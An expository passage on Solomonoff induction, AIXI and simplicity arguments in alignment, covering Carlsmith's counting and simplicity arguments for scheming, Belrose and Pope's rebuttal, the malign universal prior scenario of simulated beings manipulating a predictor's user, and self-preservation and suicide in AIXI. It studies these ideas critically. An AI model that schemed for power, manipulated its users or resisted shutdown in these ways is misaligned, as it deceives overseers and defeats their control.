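With η at 0.01 and q at 2^(−20), N is 10,485 and the squared error is at least 5,242. The construction requires an environment whose beginning is about as improbable as the whole, and under a universal prior there are infinitely many of these. One example is a run of m ones, then a zero, then m patternless bits, then zeros forever. Nearly all of this sequence's complexity lies in its beginning, so the mixture's probability for the beginning is only about w. The worst-case penalty is therefore of order η·2^K, where K is the environment's complexity in bits. Reducing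 η tenfold allows only about 3.3 more bits of complexity at the same penalty.

Averaged over environments with weights w, however, the excess squared error of ρ over ξ is at most η·ln 2, or 0.007 in the example. At every point in a sequence, the mixture's prediction is the weighted mean of the environments' predictions, and moving a distance d away from a mean raises the average squared distance by exactly d². Large errors in rare environments add very little to the average because those environments have low weight. For example, an error of 5,242 in an environment of weight 2^(−20) contributes 0.005.

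### Benchmarks and rare situations

A benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as training measures this average. In the example, 10,000 test sequences have about a 1% chance of including one from the bad environment, and an even chance requires about 727,000. A high score is therefore evidence of good performance in typical cases, but performance in a particular rare case could be almost anything. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks but poorly in some unusual environments.

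Their theorem shows that such failures can occur even when η is small, but not that training produces them. The predictor in the proof is designed to fail in one place, and a real network might spread its errors more evenly. Some evidence of uneven errors comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Li and Teng cite earlier studies in which distillation improved average performance but worsened performance for under-represented groups.

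When people deploy a predictor, some environments become more common than they were in training. If none becomes more than C times as common, the average excess over the ideal predictor for the new mixture is at most ln 2 · (√(log C) + √(Cη))². For η = 0.01, this gives:

| Largest increase in frequency, C | Bound on the average excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.007 |
| 100 | 9 |
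| 10,000 | 129 |
| 1,048,576 (only one environment, of weight 2^(−20)) | 7,900 |

The bound depends on the total weight of a family of tasks, not on the weight of each task. If a million rare tasks together make up 1% of training, a test on that family alone has C = 100. Developers can also raise a family's weight by adding examples of it, though only for families they think to include. If they devote a fraction λ of training to a family, the bound is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before.

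Switching to another universal machine also shifts the prior. If complexities on the two machines differ by up to c bits, C can be as large as 4^c. A difference of ten bits is enough to reach the last row of the table, and Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits. A predictor very close to the ideal for one machine may therefore have no useful guarantee when compared with the ideal for another.

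A developer has to know η to apply any of these bounds. The expected training loss is the sum of η and the ideal predictor's loss. Developers can estimate this sum, but for a language model nobody knows how much of it is η. The value 0.01 is also optimistic, because η covers a whole sequence. If a model's loss is 0.01 bits higher than the ideal predictor's on each of 1,000 symbols, its η is 10 bits. For an environment of weight 2^(−20), the bound is then above ten million, although the squared error over 1,000 symbols cannot exceed 2,000.

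### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models also learn by minimising log loss on the next symbol, which for them is a token (a word or part of one). Young and Witbrock proposed modelling transformers as bounded approximations to Solomonoff induction. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) make the stronger claim that training approximates the universal prior and next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction.

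Wan and Mei's proof turns a trained model into a family of programs. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, can use the model's predictions to store a string x in about −log p bits, where p is the model's probability for x. A program for x then consists of the compressed string, the number of decoding steps and a random seed with which the model continues the text. Summing 2^(−program length) over all seeds gives a computable quantity, M̄(x). It cannot exceed the Solomonoff prior M(x), which sums over these programs and all others that produce x. Better predictions shorten the compressed string and so raise M̄(x). Wan and Mei also show that the next-token probabilities derived from M̄ approximately match the model's.

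That last step would work for any computable predictor, because it uses only the lengths of the codes. If the model predicts by coin toss, so does M̄. The claim therefore depends on M̄ being close to M. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that a rising lower bound does not establish this. Training might raise M̄(x) from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−900) while some short program makes M(x) equal to 2^(−50), so M̄(x) would still lack nearly all the weight in M(x). They note that Wan and Mei explicitly assume the closeness in a later version of their argument.

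A further problem is that Wan and Mei build the model's weights into the universal machine so that the weights don't add to program length. Otherwise, ten billion 16-bit weights would add 160 billion bits. This relies on the freedom to choose a machine, which Sterkenburg objects to. It also means that every training step changes the machine, and therefore changes the M that training is supposed to approach.

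Zenil and colleagues argue that log loss alone cannot produce Solomonoff induction. A model minimises log loss by reproducing its training distribution, whatever that is, and the loss does not weight programs by their length. In the DeepMind experiments, that weighting came from the data. Zenil and colleagues grant that a network could learn something similar from other data. What a particular architecture learns from ordinary text is therefore an open empirical question.

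One study tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. It compared them with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 10% never needs more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits beyond what the code needs to encode a sequence. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The gap between model and code was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit and kept growing for three others.

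The size of the gap is limited evidence because the 10% weight is a choice. On some universal machines, a Solomonoff predictor would give the code so little weight that it could trail by 128 bits. A gap that keeps growing is better evidence, since any fixed weight limits how far a Solomonoff predictor can trail, but 256 digits is a short run. The test also ignores the probability a model gives to anything other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model.

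Young has since pointed out a gap in the original comparison. Solomonoff induction continues a single sequence, but a language model trains on many separate ones, and joining them into one string adds irrelevant information such as their order. Young's *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* defines a predictor that assigns weights to universal machines and updates them after each sequence. Its total excess loss on a dataset is at most the complexity of the process that generated the data. For a process of 1,000 bits and a million sequences, that averages at most 0.001 bits per sequence. The predictor is an ideal for training as well as prediction, but how close any language model comes to it remains unknown.

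### A bound for neural networks

Bushnaq instead derives a regret bound for networks directly. The learner starts with equal weight on all parameter settings within a large box, updates by Bayes' rule, and averages the predictions. For any reference setting, let v be the fraction of the box in which the network's log probabilities stay within ε bits of the reference's on every possible input. Over N labels, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the reference's by at most log(1/v) + Nε bits. The term log(1/v) replaces the program length in the bound for Solomonoff induction. If v is 2^(−1000), ε is 0.001 and N is 100,000, the excess is at most 1,100 bits.

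As with truncated programs, the bound still holds when new inputs differ from the old ones. Singular learning theory, the account of Bayesian learning in networks from which Bushnaq starts, assumes that all inputs come from one distribution. The bound doesn't need that assumption, but it requires the settings counted in v to agree with the reference on every input, not just on average. Estimating v for a real network is an open problem. Developers also train a single network by gradient descent instead of averaging over all settings, so the bound applies to their networks only if training favours settings that take up a large volume.

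Bushnaq offers two conjectures comparing networks and programs. The first is that a truncated program learner does nearly as well as a network learner, allowing for the extra bits needed to describe the architecture. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, since a universal machine can simulate a network. The second is the converse, which is probably false for networks in general because the definition of a network here is loose enough to include families of polynomials. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a time-limited universal machine. Bushnaq has had trouble proving it because the unused parameters must not disturb the simulation, whatever values they take.

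## Simplicity arguments about what training produces

Training data seldom determine what a neural network will do on new inputs, because many functions fit the same data. Some alignment researchers try to predict which function training will find by asking which is simplest, and they often explain simplicity in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The best-known use of this idea concerns scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates a chance of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

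### The counting argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. Carlsmith's counting argument then has four steps:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It must value gold coins in the episode, something that almost always accompanies them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Wanting paperclips, staples or happiness for all time would each give it a reason to collect coins now, provided that scheming is a good way to gain power.
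3. So more of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

The last step assumes that training is about equally likely to pick any of these models, which Carlsmith doubts. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is weak evidence of where he ate. Training also has a lot of selective power. Even with 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, 100 training steps that each halved the candidates would cancel the advantage, and a large model may go through a million steps. Carlsmith therefore relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, which he calls unprincipled and informal. It holds that because there are many ways to end up a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it.

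### The simplicity argument

A second argument, which Carlsmith takes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, adds an assumption about what training prefers:

1. A model's algorithm consists of a model of the world, a procedure for choosing actions and a goal. Its length is roughly the sum of the three lengths.
2. The first two parts are the same for schemers and non-schemers.
3. Training favours shorter algorithms.
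4. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal there is. Other models need a goal tied to what training rewards, which may be as complicated as following instructions helpfully and honestly.
5. So training favours schemers.

Carlsmith distinguishes several senses of "simple". It can mean that the network's algorithm would be short if rewritten in a language such as Python, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. It can also mean that the algorithm uses few of the network's own parameters, and Carlsmith prefers this sense because training has a limited supply of parameters. Some people use "simple" to mean only "probable", which makes "simple outcomes are more probable" true by definition.

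The first sense depends on the choice of language and is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute Kolmogorov complexity. A slightly longer program could then search through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But if this search program is only a few thousand bits long, the string it prints has a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

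Carlsmith notes that people have told him Kolmogorov complexity can be approximated, but he does not see how this deals with programs that may or may not halt, since one of them could turn out to be the shortest. His worry is justified because Kolmogorov complexity is only limit-computable. Each program found to print the string gives an upper bound, but no general method gives a matching lower bound. Showing that one goal is simpler than another would require an upper bound for the first and a lower bound for the second.

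### How large the advantage could be

Carlsmith estimates the advantage in parameters. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Leaving one out would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer needs to understand honesty too, so it saves only on how its goal refers to a concept the model already has. Picking out one of 2^50 concepts takes 50 bits, which at one parameter per bit is a twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

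Whether a 50-bit difference is small depends on how simplicity affects training. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 parameters are negligible. If training instead selects models with probability proportional to 2^(−length), as the universal prior does with programs, a goal that is 50 bits longer is 2^50, or about 10^15, times less likely. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume something like this but does not assume it himself. The universal prior cannot support the argument, because Kolmogorov expected program lengths on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, so a 50-bit advantage on one machine could be a disadvantage on another. The argument therefore needs evidence about the inductive biases of real networks.

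Carlsmith also finds one of the argument's predictions implausible. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong preference for simplicity would produce models with that goal, even if training involved only gold coins. Schemers also have to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it is safe to stop cooperating. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it leaves out most of that disadvantage.

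### Belrose and Pope's reply

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the counting argument to a case where the outcome is known. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions fail on the other problems. Counting them would suggest that the network can't learn to add, yet it did generalise to new problems. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment in which researchers succeeded in deliberately training classifiers to fit their training data and fail elsewhere. The resulting parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

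Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole disc. The post still gives counting arguments some weight as evidence, but it gives them less weight as the space being counted gets further from how developers train systems.

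Belrose and Pope object to the simplicity argument on the grounds that neural networks look nothing like Solomonoff induction. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, so it never compares programs of different lengths.

A preference for simplicity is still possible when size is fixed. Bushnaq's learner favours short programs although all its bit strings have the same length. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay expect networks to favour simple functions too, because more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Counting parameter settings might give the right answer even though, as the addition example shows, counting functions gives the wrong one.

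Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by reasoning that training should produce an overfitting network, because such a network could give the same answer to every problem outside its training set, which is simpler than adding. This parody is weaker than the first. The network would still have to distinguish the 992 training problems from the rest, and specifying them takes about 18,000 bits if they were chosen at random, much more than a program for addition.

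Exceptions with short descriptions are more of a problem. The function "add, unless the first number is 7,777" needs only about 13 bits for the number and a few more for the rule. A random set of 992 problems has a 91% chance of containing none that start with 7,777. A preference for short programs can therefore explain why networks usually generalise, but it doesn't rule out rare failures, which could include a schemer's decision to stop cooperating. Belrose and Pope reply that real networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. That would be good evidence against scheming if it holds for large models, but it concerns a particular bias of networks, not Kolmogorov complexity.

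### Measurable proxies

To measure simplicity, researchers need something computable, such as Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a family of compression algorithms. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and ends a phrase each time it reaches a sequence that has not occurred before. It splits 0101010101 into 0, 1 and 01010101. The last phrase ends only because the string ends. Strings with fewer phrases count as simpler, and the score is the number of phrases multiplied by the logarithm of the string's length.

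Another option is to choose a fixed language and find a short description in it. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They took functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs and reduced each to a small logical formula, an "or" of several "and" terms. They also list entropy, a weaker measure that depends only on the proportion of inputs that produce a yes.

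These measures can disagree about the same function, such as the one that outputs 1 when an odd number of its seven inputs are 1. A short program can compute it by adding the inputs and checking whether the total is odd. But half of its 128 outputs are ones, so its entropy is as high as possible. The smallest formula of the permitted kind has 64 terms with seven variables each, which is also the maximum. Lempel–Ziv splits the list of outputs into 13 phrases, compared with two for a constant function, so the function gets a middling score.

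A third measure is the volume of parameter space that produces a function, or equivalently the probability that a network with random parameters computes it. We could define a function with probability 2^(−20) as having a complexity of 20 bits. Carlsmith warns that simple functions would then be favoured under any distribution over parameters, so we would learn nothing specific about networks. To test whether networks favour simple functions, researchers have to compare volume with a separate measure of complexity.

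### Random networks favour compressible functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. A function's outputs for all 128 possible inputs form a string of 128 bits, so there are 2^128 functions. The team set the parameters of a ten-layer, fully connected network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

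The probability that a random network computed a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's Lempel–Ziv complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. By contrast, a function picked uniformly from all 2^128 would almost always be complex.

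The team then weakened the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range, which makes networks of this type behave chaotically. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. When the target function was simple, these networks, trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, made many more errors on the other 64 than the strongly biased networks did. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that picked at random from all functions that fit the data did no better than chance.

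Mingard and colleagues could also predict the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found by combining how often random networks produce functions of each complexity with how well those functions fit the data. This is good evidence that parameter volume explains much of what training finds in small networks. With 100 million samples, though, most functions with a probability far below 10^(−8) never appear, so for complex functions the experiment measures only an average at each level of complexity. They used a different measure of complexity for image classifiers and saw similar patterns, but could not repeat the full calculation. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training method introduces.

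### A short program that looks random

Lempel–Ziv complexity can be far above Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a Python program of about 65 characters, or 520 bits, can generate a million bits by starting with 1, repeatedly multiplying by 16,807, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 2^31 − 1. At each step, it writes 1 if the remainder is at least 2^30 and 0 otherwise. The output begins 001010011101. A standard compressor looks for repeated passages and uneven frequencies, finds almost none, and returns a file of about a million bits, nearly 2,000 times as long as the program.

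A Solomonoff predictor on a machine that runs Python would lose at most about 520 bits on this sequence. A predictor whose prior followed Lempel–Ziv complexity would lose close to a million bits, because it would have almost nothing to learn from. The ideal's guarantee therefore does not hold for the proxy.

The comparison is even less clear for Mingard and colleagues' functions, which are represented as 128-bit strings. The Python program is four times as long as these strings, so it can't serve as a shorter description of the first 128 bits of its own output. For strings this short, the choice of machine can also matter more than any difference in complexity between the strings.

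Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating the networks' prior as a proxy for the universal one. Every predictor favours short descriptions under some code, so the experiments identify one particular bias, which suits some kinds of data and not others, and do not show that networks share the universal prior's guarantees. The objection seems right, and it limits what the experiments can contribute to the debate about scheming. They support the premise that training favours functions with compressible outputs, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to list its outputs, and the experiments did not compare schemers with honest models.

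### Is the universal prior malign?

Belrose and Pope suspect that the literature on scheming grew out of an argument about Solomonoff induction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the argument in 2016, and Mark Xu set it out at length in 2020. The argument concerns someone who uses the universal prior to predict a camera's readings and bases important decisions on the predictions.

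1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. If they run for long enough, some of these universes produce intelligent beings.
2. Some of those beings realise that the universal prior includes their universe, and that people elsewhere act on its predictions.
3. They want to influence those people, so they write symbols in a place that a short program would read as their universe's output.
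4. At first they predict the camera's readings correctly, and the program containing them keeps its weight.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they write whatever leads the user to do what they want.

The program containing these beings could start with more weight than an honest one. An honest program might need 200 bits to describe our universe's laws and 300 to locate the camera's readings within it. The other program might need 200 bits for its laws and 50 to locate the place where the beings write. The beings find the camera by reasoning, which adds nothing to the program's length, but they must divide their effort among many possible targets. If this user gets a share of 2^(−50), that counts as another 50 bits, for a total of 300 against the honest program's 500. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

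The regret bound does not prevent the manipulation, because it limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. In the example, the beings have a lead of 200 bits. Each time they give the actual outcome a probability of 2^(−10), they lose 10 bits of that lead, so they can do this about 20 times before the honest program catches up.

The first step requires an enormous amount of computation, because the program has to simulate a universe until intelligent life appears. The next three require more, since the beings reason inside the simulation and have to predict events in another universe. A limit of a million steps per program would exclude any program that does this. It would also exclude the program that simulates our own universe, leaving only faster programs that predict what the camera records by other means.

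A speed prior, which penalises slow programs gradually, gives less protection. Suppose both simulations take 2^400 steps, which adds 400 bits to each. The beings' program then counts as 700 bits and the honest simulation as 900. A fast predictor with a 650-bit program and 2^20 steps counts as 670, so it starts 30 bits ahead of the beings' program. But if its predictions are worse by 0.01 bits per symbol, it loses that lead after 3,000 symbols. In practice, nobody can run a program for 2^400 steps.

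Carlsmith doubts that such unbounded arguments deserve much weight, if any, in predicting what training produces. The last two steps could still happen under a time limit if a fast program contained a reasoner directly instead of simulating its evolution. Such a program would be longer, but a network with a trillion parameters may have room for it. Whether training would produce one depends on the biases of real networks and on how much computation the extra reasoning takes. The malign-prior argument gives no reason to expect training to do so, because its reasoners come from the simulated universes that a time limit excludes.

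## AIXI and what its approximations inherit

Unlike a predictor's output, an agent's actions affect the data it receives next. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as the counterpart of Solomonoff induction for agents. At each step, an agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a rule that assigns a probability to each sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions.

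AIXI uses a universal prior over all semi-computable environments. Each gets a weight w, which is larger for environments with shorter programs, and their weighted average is the mixture ξ. To choose an action, AIXI alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts:

best action at step t = the a_t that attains max over a_t, Σ over e_t, ..., max over a_m, Σ over e_m of (r_t + ... + r_m) · ξ(e_1...e_m | a_1...a_m)

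Here a is an action, e is a percept, r is the reward in that percept, and m is the last step. If the future is infinite, later rewards count for less, and theorists scale the sum so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a total of 1.

Suppose a left button always gives a reward of 0.6, and a right button gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. With one step remaining, the left button is better, because its expected reward is 0.6 and the right button's is 0.5. With two steps remaining, the agent should try the right button first. If it gives 1, the agent presses it again for a total of 2, and if it gives 0, the agent switches to the left button for a total of 0.6. The average is 1.3, against 1.2 for pressing left twice. AIXI therefore explores without being told to, but only when exploring increases expected total reward under its mixture.

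Shane Legg and Hutter used the same quantity to define intelligence, which they described as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). The Legg–Hutter score of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. This sum equals the policy's expected reward in ξ, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that other agents can do better than AIXI in particular environments, but not on average under this prior.

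### How far AIXI is from computable

No program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine is used. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI*, with an argument much like Putnam's. If such a program existed, someone could write an environment that runs it, gives reward 0 as long as the agent's actions match its output, and gives reward 1 at every step after the first mismatch. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w. AIXI always matches, so it receives 0 forever and its expected reward falls toward 0. But the environment fits everything that has happened, so its weight is still at least w, and a different action has an expected reward of at least w. Once AIXI's expected reward falls below w, it has to deviate from the program's output, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

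Ties between actions cause a further problem. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates can converge while the order of the estimates keeps switching forever, so a guess at the best action may never settle. Accepting any action within ε of the best avoids this. Hutter's original definition for infinite futures causes another problem because it counts only rewards in worlds that never end. Under this definition, AIXI prefers an action that gives a reward of 0.01 once in a world that never ends to one that gives a reward of 1 in a world that then ends. Leike and Hutter show that, with this definition and some universal machines, no converging sequence of guesses can reach even a nearly optimal AIXI. If all rewards count, whether or not the world ends later, an ε-optimal AIXI is limit-computable for every ε above zero.

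That ε limits only how far the final choice can fall short of the best one. The current choice may fall short by more, so an action computed after any finite time is still a proxy for AIXI's.

### A prior that enforces any policy

AIXI's behaviour also depends on the universal machine, far more than Solomonoff's predictions do. In Leike and Hutter (2015), *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the central construction starts from any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and produces a universal prior under which AIXI follows it:

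1. Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first deviation, ν pays 0 forever.
3. Mix the two: ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment with positive weight in ξ still has positive weight, so ξ′ is a universal mixture too.
4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability. No evidence can favour either, so ν permanently holds 1/(1+ε) of the weight and ξ holds ε/(1+ε).
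5. A deviation earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1+ε). As long as AIXI expects more than ε from following π, it follows π.

When ε is 0.01, AIXI values a deviation at 0.0099 at most. Suppose the reward at every step is 0.02 for doing nothing and would be 1 for pressing a button. If AIXI expects the 0.02, it never presses the button.

AIXI's exploration doesn't help, because 0.0099 already includes the value of anything AIXI might learn by deviating from π. Designers can add forced exploration, as Tor Lattimore did in an agent called BayesExp. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. But this standard measures the shortfall from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap where every action gives almost no reward still meets it. BayesExp must also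 take exploratory actions that, according to its own model, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the threat in ν were real, exploring would be a disaster, and the agent cannot tell whether the threat is real from anything it has experienced while following π.

### Why prediction survives a bad prior

ξ′ is almost harmless for prediction, because it gives every sequence of percepts at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ gives it. If ε is 0.01, a predictor that uses ξ′ loses at most 7.6 bits more than one that uses ξ, even over an infinite future. Bad predictions lower the weight of the hypotheses responsible, which limits the total loss. The agent's error, however, concerns actions it never takes, so it never receives the observations that would correct it. With the same factor of 200 in the prior, it loses 98% of the available reward at every step. This is why the invariance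 theorem for Kolmogorov complexity has no counterpart for AIXI's reward.

This problem can affect even an agent whose only task is prediction. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. Under a prior that enforces π, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would earn by tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at this task if it looks only one step ahead. Such an agent risks almost no reward by deviating from π at a step where π is wrong.

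The construction also makes the Legg–Hutter score depend on the choice of machine. A computable policy can come as close as we like to the lowest possible score, because a program can store the worst agent's responses up to a step after which rewards carry too little weight to change the score much. With a prior that makes it follow such a policy, AIXI scores near the minimum when measured with the original machine.

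It is even easier to keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to score it. If AIXI's first action is to turn left, the new prior can give a weight of 0.99 to an environment where the reward is 0 forever after a left turn and 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which the policy scores within ε of the maximum.

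Defenders might exclude such machines as unnatural, for example by requiring that each machine and a reference machine can simulate each other with short programs. But with ε at 0.01, the machine behind ξ′ needs only seven extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to simulate the one behind ξ′, the extra bits mostly describe π and ε, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. The test also depends on the choice of reference machine, so the original problem remains.

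These theorems prove that bad universal priors exist, but do not show that a prior chosen for ordinary reasons would be bad. They undermine arguments of the form "an ideal agent would do this, because AIXI would". Anyone who argues this way has to name a prior or show that the conclusion holds for all of them. The theorems do not affect claims about progress on a single fixed scale. For example, *From AGI to ASI* infers from computable approximations that the score can improve continuously with more computation and data, given the right algorithms.

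### Death and the zero point of reward

Some of AIXI's behaviour depends on a technical feature of the mixture rather than on the prior. Its environments are semimeasures, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it receives no more percepts. The paper proves that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

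Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 for each step it continues, and another action would kill it. If the agent knows this, it compares 0.6 with 0 and continues. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it compares −0.4 with 0 and chooses death. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting a constant lowers the value of every option equally, so the agent's choice stays the same. Here, the value of death stays at 0 because the agent receives no percepts, and therefore no rewards, after it dies.

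Normalising the semimeasure, by rescaling the percept probabilities so that they add up to 1, restores the usual result that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, but only by removing death from the model. If an action is certain to end everything, no probability remains to rescale, so the normalised value is undefined. Designers can instead represent death as an explicit state with its own reward. Subtracting 1 from all rewards then gives −0.4 for continuing and −1 for dying, so the agent continues. The reversal therefore comes from fixing the value of death at zero while the other rewards change. A practical agent could show the same reversal if its designers count everything after shutdown as zero, but the cause would be that choice, not any resemblance to AIXI.

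The proofs of self-preservation and suicide concern an agent that knows its true environment. AIXI has to estimate the risk of death, and Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate along its actual history goes to zero, even in a dangerous environment. For example, one environment might have a 10% chance of death at each step, while a normalised version of it has no such risk. If AIXI starts with equal weight on both and survives 50 steps, the dangerous one will have 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of the safe one's weight. Death would be evidence for the dangerous environment, but a dead agent can't update on it. AIXI may still assign a high probability of death to an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff.

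Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They also warn that computable agents may behave differently from AIXI. The tripwire would work only if the agent reliably maximised the reward its designers specified and assigned zero value to its own destruction. Training an agent on negative rewards doesn't ensure either condition.

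### Computable versions

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers every program of up to l bits that runs for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that the estimate is never too high, runs them all, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any program it keeps. But the time per action grows as t·2^l, so it is no more practical than the truncated version of Solomonoff induction.

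*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a practical system that replaces both the learning and planning parts of AIXI. For learning, it uses context tree weighting, which mixes models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones and gives more weight to smaller models. For planning, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples futures from this mixture instead of considering every possible one, takes more samples for actions that look promising, and averages the rewards.

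The smaller class of models excludes many simple patterns. If rewards depended on the binary digits of √2, a short program could predict the rewards, so AIXI's mixture could learn the pattern, but context tree weighting would probably learn almost nothing. The system also loses AIXI's automatic exploration. Planning over its whole remaining lifetime would take too long, so it looks only a few steps ahead and is occasionally forced to explore.

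Veness and colleagues give a guarantee for their approximation of AIXI, but only in environments whose rules don't change, where the next percept depends on a fixed number of recent steps and no mistake is permanent. They argue that its average reward in these environments should approach the optimum with enough time and search, but acknowledge that the argument is not completely rigorous. These conditions exclude the permanent punishment that makes a prior like ξ′ so damaging. The guarantee depends on them, and AIXI has no such guarantee over all computable environments.

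The tests used small problems, such as mazes where different places look alike, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a version of Pacman with limited vision. In one, the agent moves around a four-by-four grid and sees nothing except a reward when it reaches a corner. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) says the system can reach optimal play on this grid, in a three-card version of poker, and in rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, but only with orders of magnitude more computation than Kim and Lee allowed in their own tests.

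Kim and Lee's alternative, AIQI, uses universal induction to predict its total reward over the next several steps for each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't model the environment or search ahead. A version that uses context tree weighting, as the Monte Carlo system does, earned more reward than that system in all three games for the same running time, over eight repetitions. Kim and Lee ran AIQI for 100,000 steps and the Monte Carlo system for 10,000, so the comparison is of reward per second of computation, not per step.

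A proof also shows that AIQI, with suitable settings and a small rate of random exploration, eventually stays within ε of the best value achievable from its current position. The proof assumes that one of AIQI's hypotheses correctly describes its own future rewards. Those rewards depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictions, so the hypotheses must in effect include a description of the agent.

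### Agents inside their environments

AIXI's hypotheses are semi-computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so these hypotheses generally can't describe a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons and can't be altered by anything in it. A real agent runs on hardware in the world it acts on, so events there can change its memory or stop its program. Researchers call this embeddedness.

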